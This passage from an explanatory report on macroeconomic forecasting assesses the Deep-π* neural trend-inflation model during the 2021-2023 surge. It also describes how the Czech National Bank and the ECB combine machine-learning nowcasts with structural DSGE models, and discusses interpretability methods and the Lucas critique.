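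The prices group, which includes oil and commodity prices, contributes at most 0.70 points in any of the four estimates. Montes-Galdón takes this as a sign that the trend responded little to temporary supply disruptions and mostly to demand and monetary conditions. However, a group's contribution can reflect more than one kind of shock. Employment, for example, can rise because firms want more workers or because more people want jobs.

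Goulet Coulombe's network attributed the start of the same surge to expectations. Each model can attribute the surge only to its own inputs. None of the nine groups in Deep-π\* represents inflation expectations, and Goulet Coulombe's basic network has no hemisphere for money.

In earlier decades, the attributions are plausible in some periods and strange in others. Interest and exchange rates contributed most to the fall in the trend during the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve tightened policy sharply. In the 2010s, the trend moved by less than two points, but housing supposedly lowered it by 4.9 to 8.5 points while the other groups raised it by a similar amount. Such large contributions that nearly cancel suggest that the network is balancing related series against each other, so economists should be wary of explaining the decade by any one of them.

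### Forecasts during the surge

Montes-Galdón tested the model's forecasts on the 36 monthly re-estimations. All of them use the September 2026 data vintage, so each excludes data for later months but includes later revisions to earlier data.

One month ahead, Deep-π\*'s RMSFE was 5 to 9% lower than the Stock-Watson model's and 8 to 12% lower than that of a random walk, which here predicts that inflation will equal its average over the past year. For average inflation over the next twelve months, it was 15 to 18% and 24 to 26% lower, respectively. Compared with a twelve-lag autoregression, Deep-π\* was up to 4% more accurate one month ahead and 4 to 7% less accurate over twelve months, but neither difference was statistically significant.

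The comparison with the autoregression is the most informative because the inflation equation in Deep-π\* has the same twelve lags, with the trend in place of a constant average. If the autoregression alone did as well, the trend and the 122 indicators behind it did not improve the point forecasts in these years. They may have improved the predicted range of outcomes. In forecasts for the next twelve months, the forward-looking trend had the highest log scores, but its lead over the autoregression was not significant either.

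The network's flexibility also had mixed results. Montes-Galdón estimated a version with a single linear layer and constant volatility. Its trend followed the same path as the encoder's but was more than twice as volatile from month to month. Its predicted distributions were significantly worse for the current trend, but its twelve-month point forecasts were as accurate as the encoder's for the forward-looking trend. The linear version also did not randomly switch off units, so some of the encoder's advantage may come from better protection against overfitting.

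The forward-looking trend looks best against professional forecasts in early 2021. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2021 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2021), the panel expected consumer-price inflation of 2.5% in the current quarter and an average of 2.20% a year over the next ten years. For the following twelve months, the November 2026 version of Montes-Galdón's paper puts the professionals' forecast at 2.0%. The forward-looking trend suggested nearly 4%, and actual inflation was 7.3%. By the third quarter, the model forecast 7.5% with the encoder and 6.8% with the attention design, while the professionals still expected 2.8%. Actual inflation was 8.1%.

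The next table shows root mean squared errors in percentage points for twelve quarterly forecasts of average inflation over the next year. The errors come from the October 2026 version, in which the professionals' first forecast is 2.2% instead of 2.0%.

| Forecast | Rise (early 2021 to mid-2022) | Fall (mid-2022 to late 2023) | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional forecasters | 4.29 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
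| Forward-looking trend, encoder | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Forward-looking trend, attention | 2.15 | 2.13 | 2.14 |
| Autoregression | 2.47 | 1.69 | 2.12 |
| Stock-Watson model | 2.82 | 2.53 | 2.68 |
| Random walk | 3.46 | 3.02 | 3.25 |

During the rise, Deep-π\* was about twice as accurate as the professionals, but the autoregression was nearly as accurate as Deep-π\*. Much of its advantage over the professionals therefore came from following recent inflation, which a simple model also does.

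The early warning also depended on training the network, at the end of a sample, on whatever part of the following year had already occurred. In the December 2020 estimation, for example, the network compares the forecasts for June 2020 with the six months of inflation since then. Montes-Galdón reports that if the network had been trained only on full twelve-month periods, the forward-looking trend would have risen later in 2021 and stayed high for longer in 2022. Using incomplete years is sensible, but Montes-Galdón chose the design after seeing the surge, and a forecaster in 2020 might have chosen differently.

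The test also covers only one rise and fall in inflation. The 36 twelve-month windows overlap and span just under four years, so they provide far less evidence than 36 non-overlapping windows would.

### The labour-market link that weakened

As the US labour market tightened and inflation rose in 2021, the network learned to treat labour-market tightness as a sign of inflation. In the encoder, employment's contribution to the forward-looking trend's rise since January 2019 grew from 2.1 points in March 2021 to 4.5 in December 2021 and 5.6 in June 2022, each estimated with data up to that month. In the attention design, the contribution was 3.0 points in December 2021 and 5.0 in June 2022. The labour market was still very tight in mid-2022, so the model predicted that high inflation would continue, and in the third quarter it still forecast about 8% for the following year. Inflation then fell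 while the labour market remained tight.

The change in the learned relation is clear in the estimates for one month. The table gives employment's contribution to the change in the forward-looking trend between January 2019 and June 2022.

| Estimation | Encoder | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Data up to June 2022 | 5.55 | 5.03 |
| Data up to December 2025 | 1.66 | −0.27 |

Both rows use the same figures for employment up to June 2022, because Montes-Galdón used one data vintage throughout. The difference between them comes almost entirely from the network's weights, and it is much larger than the differences between networks trained from different random starts. In the June 2022 estimate, the labour market was the main reason the trend was high, but in the later estimate from the attention design, it had slightly lowered the trend.

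A simple regression shows why a model adapts slowly to such a break. Suppose that in each of twelve months, a labour market one unit tighter than normal raises inflation by 4 points. After that, the same tightness raises it by only 1 point. If the labour market stays equally tight and every month has the same weight, the estimated effect after six more months is

(12 × 4 + 6 × 1) / 18 = 3

and after twelve it is still 2.5. The model goes on predicting too much inflation a year after the break. More history from before the break would slow the adjustment further, whereas a moving window would speed it up but leave less data for estimating everything else.

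Montes-Galdón mentions easing supply bottlenecks and tighter monetary policy as possible reasons for the weaker link, but the model can't separate their effects. Any reduction in inflation from tighter policy does not appear in the decomposition, where the contribution of interest and exchange rates to the forward-looking trend rose by 0.3 to 0.4 points between the June 2022 and June 2023 estimations.

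A DSGE model has separate equations for the central bank's decisions and for supply shocks, so it can at least represent these explanations, though that does not guarantee a better forecast. The Stock-Watson model has no labour-market link that could break, but its errors as inflation fell were larger than Deep-π\*'s because its trend was also slow to come down. The autoregression did better than both, and the professional forecasters did much better than any of the models.

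Econometric models can also let the link change over time. *A New Model of Trend Inflation Using Disaggregates, Survey Expectations, and Uncertainty* (Tallman and Zaman, 2026) combines surveys of long-run expectations with a Phillips curve whose strength varies. Goulet Coulombe's variant also lets the output gap's coefficient drift with the date. A drifting coefficient helps a model adjust after a relation has changed, but the forecaster still has to assume a value for the coming year, and in mid-2022 a value based on recent experience would have been wrong.

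## How central banks combine machine-learning and structural forecasts

In a central bank, economists adjust the models' output before it reaches the board that sets interest rates, whereas Deep-π\* turns its indicators into a forecast without human judgement. The Czech National Bank has described this process in detail. Its machine-learning models help estimate growth in the current quarter, and its economists pass the estimate to a DSGE model called g3+, which produces the medium-term forecast. The European Central Bank (ECB) and the national central banks of the European Union also build their projections around structural models and use other models for inputs and checks.

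### A random forest against the bank's economists

The Czech National Bank nowcasts GDP with a weighted average of eight models, giving more weight to those that have been more accurate. According to *CNB's Forecasting and Policy Analyses System* (2024), the models include dynamic factor models, an index of high-frequency data called Rushin, and five machine-learning methods: ridge regression, lasso, elastic net, a support vector machine and a random forest. Ridge, lasso and elastic net are linear regressions with shrinkage, so only the last two methods can fit nonlinear relationships. The models draw on about 30 series. In out-of-sample tests, this system reduced nowcast errors by almost 20% after 2021, but the bank doesn't report how much of the gain came from machine learning and how much from averaging several models.

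The bank has since compared the random forest alone with its economists, who used all the bank's models and their own judgement. The forest has 1,000 trees, and nobody adjusts its forecast. Both had the same data, including weekly figures on electricity consumption and truck traffic, and made their forecasts on the same day. The forest's average error for quarterly GDP was 0.22 percentage points and the economists' was 0.21, according to *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (EconoTimes, 2026). Governor Aleš Michl presented the result in *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*, a lecture at Kyoto University that the Bank for International Settlements published in November 2026.

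The comparison has run live since 2023, which rules out the leakage that affects tests of pretrained models on past data. But it can cover at most 15 quarters, from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Over that period, a gap of 0.01 percentage points in the average error adds up to only 0.15 points, so a single quarter could reverse the ranking. It also began after the pandemic, so it did not test the forest on a collapse like that of 2020, which tree-based models are poorly suited to forecasting.

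The two forecasts are probably not independent either, because the economists had all the bank's models, including a random forest. Their error of 0.21 therefore doesn't show how well they would do without machine learning. If the bank picked the random forest from its five machine-learning methods after seeing the results, that method's past accuracy probably overstates how well it will do in future. EconoTimes doesn't report when the bank chose it, or how a simple autoregression did over the same quarters.

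*Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* (2016) tested a dynamic factor model, an older method that doesn't use machine learning, on data vintages from 2005 to 2012 and found it about as accurate as the bank's own nowcasts. The average of the two forecasts was more accurate than either alone, so each must have contained information the other lacked. Averaging the random forest's forecasts with those of today's economists would show whether the economists still add anything. But a related paper covering 2005 to 2014, *Forecasting Czech GDP using mixed frequency data models*, found that the bank did better than the models at short horizons, while some of the models matched or slightly beat it at longer ones.

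### From the nowcast to the core model

The GDP nowcast covers one variable and one quarter, but the Board needs forecasts of inflation, growth, the exchange rate and interest rates over the next few years. These forecasts come from g3+, the bank's core model since the third quarter of 2019 (Brázdik, Musil and colleagues, 2025). It describes households, producers, importers, the government and the central bank, and 30% of its households spend their whole labour income each quarter. It also has an attached smaller model of the bank's main euro-area trading partners.

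The forecast takes shape in four steps:

1. Economists run a Kalman smoother on the historical data, with nowcasts in place of figures that are not yet available. This gives estimates of the model's hidden variables and of the shocks that have hit the economy.
2. For the first quarter of the forecast, they fix inflation and the exchange rate at their short-term forecasts. They treat output and the labour market differently, choosing a combination of structural shocks that brings g3+ into line with the short-term outlook.
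3. They enter outside forecasts for the foreign economy, government consumption and regulated prices for the whole horizon. Software finds shocks that produce these paths, and g3+ calculates the rest.
4. Satellite models, which cover details that the core model leaves out, use the result to forecast variables such as credit. One satellite splits the inflation forecast into food, fuel and core prices.

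Fixing inflation in the second step is like setting κ, the noise factor in Drautzburg's method, close to zero. Economists incorporate the GDP nowcast less mechanically, choosing the shocks themselves instead of using the Kalman filter to select them.

How economists at the Czech National Bank interpret a surprise in one variable can change the forecast that its structural model, g3+, makes for every other variable. Suppose wages come in higher than g3+ predicted. If the economists attribute this to a wage-push shock, g3+ predicts higher inflation and interest rates, a stronger koruna, weaker exports and slightly lower GDP. If they think firms made one-off payments, they can stop the surprise from affecting the rest of the forecast. Since 2024, the bank has used machine learning in its wage nowcasts to guide this judgement.

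Much of what a machine-learning model learns never reaches g3+. If the random forest lowers its GDP nowcast because truck traffic fell, the economists still have to decide whether the cause was weaker foreign demand or something else. The nowcasting models use published indicators, and nothing in the bank's account suggests that it trains them on g3+'s states, residuals or simulated data. The bank therefore combines the two kinds of model through its economists, without the formal two-stage loop that researchers have proposed.

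At the start of the pandemic, the bank changed its usual procedure and had the short-term forecasting team prepare the outlook for the entire horizon, using g3+ mainly as a consistency check.

### What expert judgement adds

The Czech National Bank compared its published forecasts from 2010 to 2019 with g3+ simulations that contained no expert judgement. The table gives the difference in root mean squared error, so a negative number means the published forecast was more accurate.

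| Variable | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer-price inflation | −66% | −18% |
| GDP growth | −41% | −28% |
| Three-month interest rate | −73% | −71% |
| Koruna-euro exchange rate | −45% | −8% |

The gains are much larger than those in the academic tests, where a hybrid often improves on its benchmark by only 1 or 2%. But part of the 41% gain probably comes from newer data rather than human insight, because GDP nowcasts enter g3+ through expert judgement.

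The economists also had an advantage from 2013 to 2017, when interest rates were stuck near zero and the bank intervened to hold down the koruna. They knew the policy, while g3+ is not designed to account for either condition. The interest-rate forecast is also partly self-fulfilling, because the Board uses it as a guide when it sets rates. On the other hand, the simulations covered years that the bank had already used to check and adjust the model, which should have made the model look better than it would have in real time.

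### When the Board disagrees

The Board sees the short-term outlook and the draft forecast at two preparatory meetings, where it can ask for different assumptions or extra scenarios. The published forecast remains the staff's, but the Board can adopt one of the scenarios or explain why it takes a different view.

It used this freedom in 2022, when Czech inflation peaked at 18%. As Michl (2026) recalls in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*, the DSGE model implied raising the policy rate from 7% to 8, 9, 10% or more. The Board kept it at 7%. Its members thought that most of the inflation came from imported costs, which Czech interest rates could not lower, and that the model ignored firms' ability to avoid high rates by borrowing in euros, as they had begun to do. The model also implied that the koruna would strengthen only if rates kept rising, but the koruna reached a record high in spring 2023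 with the policy rate still at 7%. Inflation fell to 2% by February 2024.

Michl regards this as a failure of the DSGE model. The exchange-rate forecast was clearly wrong, but the fall in inflation is harder to interpret because world prices of commodities and goods also eased, which Michl calls crucial. Nobody knows how fast inflation would have fallen with a policy rate of 10%. The staff were also willing to change g3+. In 2022 they simulated a central bank that looks further ahead when it responds to inflation, and this setting later became part of the official forecast.

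The Board disagreed with how the model represented the effects of interest rates on borrowing, the currency and prices. A more accurate nowcast would not have settled this disagreement, because a random forest that estimates current GDP does not estimate these effects.

### The ECB and the national central banks

The Czech bank is unusual in building its forecasts around a DSGE model. *The ESCB forecasting models*, by Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, surveyed the ECB and 23 national central banks in the first half of 2024. Most of them produce their main projections with semi-structural models, whose equations have an economic meaning but follow the data more closely than DSGE models do and depend less on a complete theory of behaviour. Some use DSGE models instead, and value them particularly for analysing what would have happened under different conditions. The banks do much of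 their short-term forecasting with time-series models.

Euro-area projections start with forecasts for individual countries. In June and December, the ECB and the national central banks each forecast with their own models and resolve their differences through peer review. In March and September, the ECB uses only its own models. It adds up the country forecasts and checks the total against separate models of the whole euro area. Every quarter, the national central banks also make short-term inflation forecasts, usually for one year, and these replace the main models' inflation figures for that period. The main models therefore have more influence on the later years of a projection than on the first.

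Angelini and colleagues define expert judgement as a departure from the core model's own prediction. If a satellite model forecasts GDP well but not its components, economists adjust consumption, investment or trade in the core model until the total matches the satellite's forecast. The ECB counts this adjustment as expert judgement even though the GDP figure came from a model. A machine-learning nowcast used this way would also be counted as judgement, so the published label can hide how much machine learning contributes.

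The report's proposals mostly address this problem. It recommends common rules for reporting how much of a projection comes from outside assumptions and how much from judgement. Work is also under way on ways to measure judgement against a core model run without adjustments. In July 2026, the ECB published Kornprobst's *Still fit for purpose?*, a blog post on upgrading its models for an age of uncertainty.

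Machine learning can also measure the risks around a finished projection. EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, carries what appears to be an ECB blog post about using a quantile regression forest to do this. Such a forest keeps the whole distribution of past outcomes in each group, not just their average. Suppose similar conditions led to inflation of 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.3 and 5.2% in the past. An ordinary forest would predict the average, 2.6%. The quantile forest also gives a median of 2.0% and a one-in-five chance of inflation above 5%. If the official projection is 2.2%, three of the five outcomes are below it, but the 5.2% outcome is much further from it than any of the others. Economists can use the forest to identify this risk without changing the projection.

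Blaha, Botka and colleagues (2026), including Michl, apply the same method to Czech inflation in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation*. Their version outperformed linear benchmarks and uses Shapley values to show which indicators drive the risks. The Czech National Bank (CNB) has also tried general-purpose language models. *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* describes an initial test and draws no firm conclusions. Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI's limits as inflation forecasting tool* reports that the test covered forecasts for 2019 to 2024, so the models may have learned from texts written after the forecast dates.

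In the forecasting systems described here, machine learning has the following roles.

| Task | Main tool | Role of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Czech GDP in the current quarter | Average of eight models | Input |
| Recent and current Czech wages | Several nowcasting models | Input, through expert judgement |
| GDP of main trading partners, first two forecast quarters | Regressions on monthly indicators and a tree-based VAR | Input |
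| Risks around an inflation projection | Quantile regression forest | Check |
| Czech medium-term forecast | g3+ | None inside the model |
| Czech policy scenarios | g3+ | None |

### Why the structural model stays at the centre

A central bank needs its forecasts to be consistent with one another. If separate machine-learning models predicted wages, inflation, the exchange rate and interest rates, each forecast might be accurate, but the combination could make no economic sense. *The updated g3+ core forecasting model* (2024), an article from the Czech National Bank, lists keeping forecasts mutually consistent as one of the model's main functions.

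The bank also uses g3+ to explain its forecasts and forecast errors. Each quarter, it attributes the gap between inflation and the 2% target to specific shocks, and shows how new data, external assumptions and judgement have changed the interest-rate forecast. Once a year, it reruns an old forecast with the foreign and fiscal conditions that actually occurred. Any error that disappears came from the original assumptions about those conditions, and the rest may point to a fault in the model.

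Central banks also keep structural models because economists can use them to run scenarios. With g3+, the Czech National Bank's structural model, they can estimate what would happen if the bank kept interest rates unchanged or if Russia stopped supplying energy to Europe. A random forest trained to predict GDP from current indicators can't be used for the interest-rate scenario because it has no equation for the central bank's decision.

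A scenario describes what might happen, but not how likely it is. Adrian, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, propose weighting several scenarios so that their combination matches a separate probability forecast. In a simplified example, output has a 5% chance of falling in the baseline and a 60% chance in a credit crunch. If a statistical model puts the overall chance at 16%, the credit crunch gets a weight of 20%, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60% = 16%. The full method compares whole distributions instead of single probabilities. A quantile regression forest could supply the probabilities while structural models supply the scenarios, though Adrian and colleagues present the method as a proposal, not as current practice.

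A central bank can keep a structural model at the centre of its forecasting and still produce a forecast that differs substantially from the model's. In December 2018, the Federal Reserve's staff predicted that US output would grow by 2.4% in 2019, while their main semi-structural model predicted 1.1%. Adrian and colleagues explain that the staff forecast combines several models with outside forecasts, market information and judgement.

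A core model keeps its forecasts consistent with one another, so one wrong mechanism can distort several of them at once. In 2022, the Czech model's treatment of interest rates affected its forecasts of the koruna and inflation as well as the policy it implied. The bank's inflation forecasts from 2021 were the least accurate since 2008 because they showed inflation returning to target quickly. Economists can correct the errors they notice, but each correction makes it harder to tell how much of the forecast still comes from the model.

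According to its page on the *External review of the CNB's monetary policy analytical and modelling framework*, the Czech bank had been one of the few central banks to rely on a DSGE model alone. The three outside reviews disagreed about what to do next. Roman Šustek recommended keeping and upgrading g3+ and adding other tools, Hinge (2025) reports in *Branching path*. According to Michl, the main conclusion was to use a variety of models instead of relying on one. The bank decided to develop an alternative macroeconomic model to supplement its existing tools, and expected the whole process to take two or three years. In spring 2026, Moučka, Pokorný and Vivodíková still described g3+ as the core model that unifies the bank's forecasts in *Assessment of the fulfilment of the 2024 forecasts*.

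## What a mixed forecast can and cannot explain

Economists at the Czech central bank can trace a change in the inflation forecast from g3+, their structural model, to named shocks, but they have to find their own explanation for the random forest's GDP nowcast. In any forecast that combines the two kinds of model, economists can attribute the structural part to causes they defined in advance, but for the machine-learning part they can at best find out which inputs or past episodes the model relied on.

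### Why a linear model's decomposition is exact

In a linearised DSGE model, the hidden states follow xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B εₜ and the data follow yₜ = C xₜ₋₁ + D εₜ. Drautzburg repeatedly substitutes the first equation into the second, which gives

yₜ₊ₕ = C Aʰ xₜ₋₁ + D εₜ₊ₕ + C B εₜ₊ₕ₋₁ + C A B εₜ₊ₕ₋₂ + … + C Aʰ⁻¹ B εₜ

The first term is the baseline, the path the economy would have followed without any shocks from quarter t onwards. Each later term is one quarter's shocks multiplied by their effect on quarter t + h. Because the terms are added together, the effect of a monetary-policy shock doesn't depend on which other shocks hit the economy, and they sum exactly to the observed figure. A forecast can be broken down the same way, with future shocks set to zero. An inflation forecast of 3.0 might consist of a baseline of 2.0, plus 0.7 from past monetary policy and 0.3 from past price markups.

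A structural VAR has the same property. *Power play* (2026), a study of European electricity markets, writes the forecast error as a sum of past shocks, each weighted by its estimated effect over time. The standard decomposition traces the data back to the infinite past, which is valid only for a stable VAR. The electricity series are very persistent, so the study counts shocks from a chosen starting date instead.

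Without linearity, the effects of individual shocks no longer add up to their combined effect. Suppose a demand shock alone would raise inflation by 1 point and a supply shock alone would also raise it by 1 point, but together they raise it by 3 because firms are already at full capacity. The extra point can't be assigned to either shock. *Nonlinear Forecast Error Variance Decompositions with Hermite Polynomials* (2025) measures how large this unassigned part can be. In its nonlinear model, the shocks' linear contributions explain only about 60% of the long-run forecast variance of fiscal policy, credit, monetary policy and public debt, compared with 100% in a linear model.

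Economists rely on assumptions to label the shocks behind a VAR's forecast errors. Suppose a VAR underpredicts both inflation and output growth by 1 point in the same quarter, and that the two errors each have a variance of 1 and are correlated at 0.5. If the economist assumes that output shocks can't affect inflation within the quarter, the price shock accounts for the whole inflation error. If the economist assumes instead that price shocks can't affect output within the quarter, the output shock accounts for half of the inflation error. Both versions produce the same forecasts and fit the data equally well, so the economist can't use the data to tell which is right.

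Economists can make a weaker assumption, such as that demand shocks move inflation and output in the same direction and supply shocks move them in opposite directions. Under that assumption, demand could have contributed anything from 0.5 to 1.08 points in this example. If the two surprises were normally uncorrelated, the range would be 0 to 1.21. *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2026) finds that such restrictions reveal little about what drove inflation in most spending categories and periods.

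### Inputs and past episodes

Permutation importance is the simplest measure of what a machine-learning model relies on. An analyst shuffles the values of one predictor and records how much less accurate the model becomes. This measures the predictor's average importance, not its role in a particular forecast, and it can mislead when predictors overlap. If payrolls and hours worked carry nearly the same information, shuffling one leaves the other intact, so both may look unimportant.

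Shapley values divide a single forecast among its inputs, but they split interactions between inputs by convention. In Deep-π\*, two network designs produced nearly the same trend but different main causes for its rise. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) applies the same rule to a structural model, dividing the effect of a simulated change among groups of parameters. The shares add up to the total effect, and a group that changes nothing gets zero. These properties hold in any model, so the economic meaning of the shares has to come from the parameters or inputs themselves. A parameter for how often firms change prices has such a meaning, but a column of payroll data can reflect many different causes.

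The number of inputs is another difficulty. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, argue that with 150 correlated variables, the effect of changing one while holding the others fixed is almost meaningless, even in a linear regression. Macroeconomic datasets have many variables but few dates, so they explain a forecast by dates instead. For ridge regression, the linear regression with shrinkage that Pellegrino also used, the forecast is

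ŷ = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_N y_N, where w = xX′(XX′ + λI)⁻¹

Here y₁ to y_N are the past values of the series to be forecast, x holds the current predictors, and each row of X holds the predictors for one past quarter. The strength of the shrinkage is λ, and I is the identity matrix. The product xX′ measures how similar current conditions are to those in each past quarter, and the inverse adjusts for past quarters that resemble each other. The formula gives exactly the same forecast as the usual regression coefficients. Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber call this the dual interpretation.

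Suppose there is only one past quarter, in which two standardised indicators were 2 and 1, and they are now 1 and 2. The similarity is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4, and the past quarter's similarity to itself is 2² + 1² = 5. The weight is 4 / 5 = 0.8 without shrinkage, and 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.4 with λ = 5. Without shrinkage, identical conditions would get a weight of 1 and exactly opposite conditions a weight of −1. With a negative weight, the model predicts the opposite of the past outcome, for example high inflation because conditions are the opposite of those in a slump.

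Tree ensembles produce such weights directly. In the earlier six-month example, the tree predicted 36 because it averaged squared returns of 40 and 32, so each of those two months has a weight of one half. Bagging averages these weights over all the trees, and the averaged weights are never negative. For a neural network whose last layer is linear, the same formula, applied to the outputs of the layer before it, reproduces the network's forecasts with more than 99% accuracy.

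### Which past the models relied on

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained several models on US data from 1961 to 2019 and examined their forecasts of inflation after the pandemic. Inflation in the first quarter of 2021 was 4%. Most of the models spread their weights fairly evenly over the sample and predicted close to the historical average of 3.6%. The hemisphere network described earlier and kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear version of ridge regression, gave substantial weight to the 1970s and predicted higher inflation. The hemisphere network gave its largest weight to the second quarter of 1979, when the second oil crisis was beginning. Kernel ridge regression also gave weight to the first oil crisis, and its forecast was too high.

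A policymaker can dispute a comparison with 1979 more easily than a list of several hundred coefficients. The weights can also help an analyst spot a bad forecast. For the third quarter of 2020, some models predicted inflation as low as −5%, while the actual figure was 4.5%. The hemisphere network and ridge regression treated conditions in early 2020 as the opposite of those in the late 1970s, which pushed their forecasts into deflation. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that an analyst could have removed these implausible contributions. But the analyst would have had to judge in mid-2020 which comparisons were implausible, and the researchers chose this example knowing the outcome.

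The dual interpretation also applies to ordinary econometric models. An autoregression with added common factors had negative weights totalling −18.8 for the same quarter. All its weights summed to 1, so the positive ones must have totalled 19.8. The forecast was therefore a small difference between two large weighted sums of past inflation, which makes it fragile and leaves it without a simple explanation, even though the model is purely econometric.

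Resemblance to a past episode doesn't establish a cause. In 2022, several of the models wrongly predicted a significant contraction in US output because they gave heavy weight to earlier periods of rapid interest-rate increases. Economists could see from the weights which periods the models were relying on, but not that the comparison would fail. Economists also have to work out what makes the periods similar, such as energy prices or the policy stance.

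Even the researchers who developed the method describe one forecast in two ways. In one passage of the working paper, boosted trees spread their weights for early 2021 almost evenly and predict inflation of about 3.6%. In *Explaining machine learning based forecasts through historical analogies*, a shorter account by Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and Göbel, the same kind of model predicts inflation only modestly above 2% because it gives more weight to the last 30 years of low inflation.

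*LGB+* (2026) makes the method more detailed by dividing the weights between the parts of a combined model, and can list the individual quarters that mattered most. The method works well for Pellegrino's trees, where every weight belongs to an actual month, but it would help little with Moirai, whose training series come from many fields and have no common history. For Chib and colleagues' transformers, many of the most similar episodes would be simulated quarters. The DSGE model's shocks are known for each of those quarters, so economists could look up which shocks came before them. But this would describe the simulated economy, and could miss whatever the transformer learned from real data.

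### Attributing the rise from 3.0 to 4.0

In the local-level example, an outside forecast of 5.0 raised the model's forecast of next quarter's inflation from 3.0 to 4.0. Next quarter's inflation is the sum of today's trend, a new trend shock and temporary noise. The outside forecast was 2.0 above the model's original forecast, and the filter divides this gap among these three parts and the outside forecaster's error in proportion to their variances.

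| Possible source of the gap | Variance | Amount assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Today's trend is higher than estimated | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A new trend shock | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Temporary noise next quarter | 1 | 0.50 |
| Error in the outside forecast | 2 | 1.00 |

The first three amounts add up to the rise of 1.0, and they would be the same whatever led the machine-learning model to predict 5.0. If that prediction reflected a coming rise in fuel tax, which lifts prices only once, the forecast for later quarters should have stayed at 3.0, whereas if it reflected a lasting acceleration in wages, all of the rise might persist. The structural model forecasts 3.5 for later quarters in both cases because it receives only the number 5.0.

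Giving the outside forecast more weight doesn't improve the attribution. Drautzburg shows that in a simple case with one forecast, the forecast's noise variance scales the whole update up or down. Setting the noise variance of the 5.0 forecast to zero would double the amounts to 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 but leave their proportions unchanged.

The proportions depend on the model's own variances. Suppose the noise variance were 0.4 instead of 1, and the trend-shock variance 1.28 instead of 0.5. The variance of the model's forecast would still be 2, so the outside forecast would still raise the model's forecast from 3.0 to 4.0. But the filter would assign 0.16 of that increase to today's trend, 0.64 to a new trend shock and only 0.20 to noise. Later forecasts would rise to 3.8. Two economists using these different variances could therefore agree on next quarter's inflation but disagree about why it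 would be higher.

Outside forecasts for more than one quarter would help to separate lasting changes from temporary ones. Suppose the machine-learning model predicts 5.0 for next quarter and 3.0 for the quarter after, with independent errors that each have a variance of 2. With the original variances, the filter raises next quarter's trend by 0.41. If the machine-learning model predicts 5.0 for both quarters, the filter raises the trend by 0.76. The forecasts still don't show whether wages or something else caused the changes.

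Drautzburg's decomposition of US output growth shows the same issue in a full DSGE model, the Smets-Wouters model, using the information available in the first quarter of 2008. Adding the Survey of Professional Forecasters, with κ at 0.01, made the forecast more pessimistic, gave risk-premium shocks a large role, and made the drag from investment-specific technology more persistent. Only the estimated shocks for the current and future quarters changed, because the model's regular data already determined the earlier ones.

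A larger role for risk-premium shocks fits what happened later in 2008. But the survey forecasts in this test covered only output growth, inflation and the Treasury bill rate, and the Smets-Wouters model uses no data on credit spreads. The decomposition attributes the weaker forecasts to the combination of shocks most likely to produce them, given the model's estimated variances and responses. This is an economically consistent interpretation of the forecasts, but it can't show whether the professional forecasters were worried about banks, house prices or something else.

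### Policy changes and the Lucas critique

Policymakers also want to know what would happen if they acted differently. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data are a poor guide to this, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) restates the problem as a feedback rule. In a simple version, let g be the gap between inflation and its target, and let i be the deviation of the interest rate from its normal level:

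gₜ₊₁ = A gₜ + B iₜ and iₜ = F gₜ, so gₜ₊₁ = (A + BF) gₜ

Suppose A = 1, B = −0.2 and F = 1.5, so the central bank raises the interest rate by 1.5 points for every point of excess inflation. Excess inflation then shrinks to 0.7 of its size each quarter, falling from 4 points to about 1 point in a year. A machine-learning model trained on these data could forecast inflation very well. If the central bank then responded only a third as strongly (F = 0.5), excess inflation would shrink to 0.9 of its size each quarter, and 2.6 points would remain after a year. The machine-learning model would still predict about 1 point, because it can't separate A from B when the interest rate and inflation always moved together in its training data.

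An economist who knows A and B can recalculate the path for any F. But Lucas also objected that A and B may themselves depend on policy. For example, firms that expect a weaker response to inflation may raise their prices sooner. A DSGE model tries to account for this by letting households and firms change their behaviour when the policy rule changes. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* argues that Lucas overstated the difficulty, because economists can separate A from B using policy changes that were not a response to the economy. This solves the estimation problem, but the estimates are useful for a new policy only if A and B stay the same.

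Past data are a safer guide to the effects of small, temporary policy changes than to those of large or lasting ones. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), which uses responses estimated from past data, acknowledges that people would notice a long series of policy surprises in the same direction. It cites Eric Leeper and Tao Zha's argument that the public may take a long time to notice a modest change. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) discusses a formal condition under which past responses remain valid, namely that policy affects private behaviour only through the expected path of the policy instrument, such as the interest rate. The estimated responses can't show whether this condition holds.

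*Predictive economics* extends the critique to machine learning, warning that models without structural relationships may fail when the policy regime changes and people adapt. The weakening of the labour-market link in Deep-π\* may be an example, though its cause is uncertain.

Adding a machine-learning forecast to a DSGE model doesn't remove this limitation. In the running example, the outside forecast of 5.0 assumes that the central bank follows its usual policy. If an economist kept the forecast at 5.0 while simulating much higher interest rates, the filter would find shocks that offset the tighter policy, and the policy would seem to have little effect. It is better to estimate the shocks under the usual policy, then change the policy while keeping those shocks. In a linear model, however, the shocks affect both simulations equally and cancel out when the economist compares them. The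 machine-learning forecast can therefore improve the baseline, but the estimated effect of the policy comes entirely from the DSGE model.

That estimate is only as good as the model's assumptions. In 2022, the Czech central bank's Board rejected advice based on its DSGE model because it doubted those assumptions. McDonald and Shalizi's test with swapped data series suggests that a reasonable forecasting record is weak evidence that a structural model describes people's behaviour correctly.

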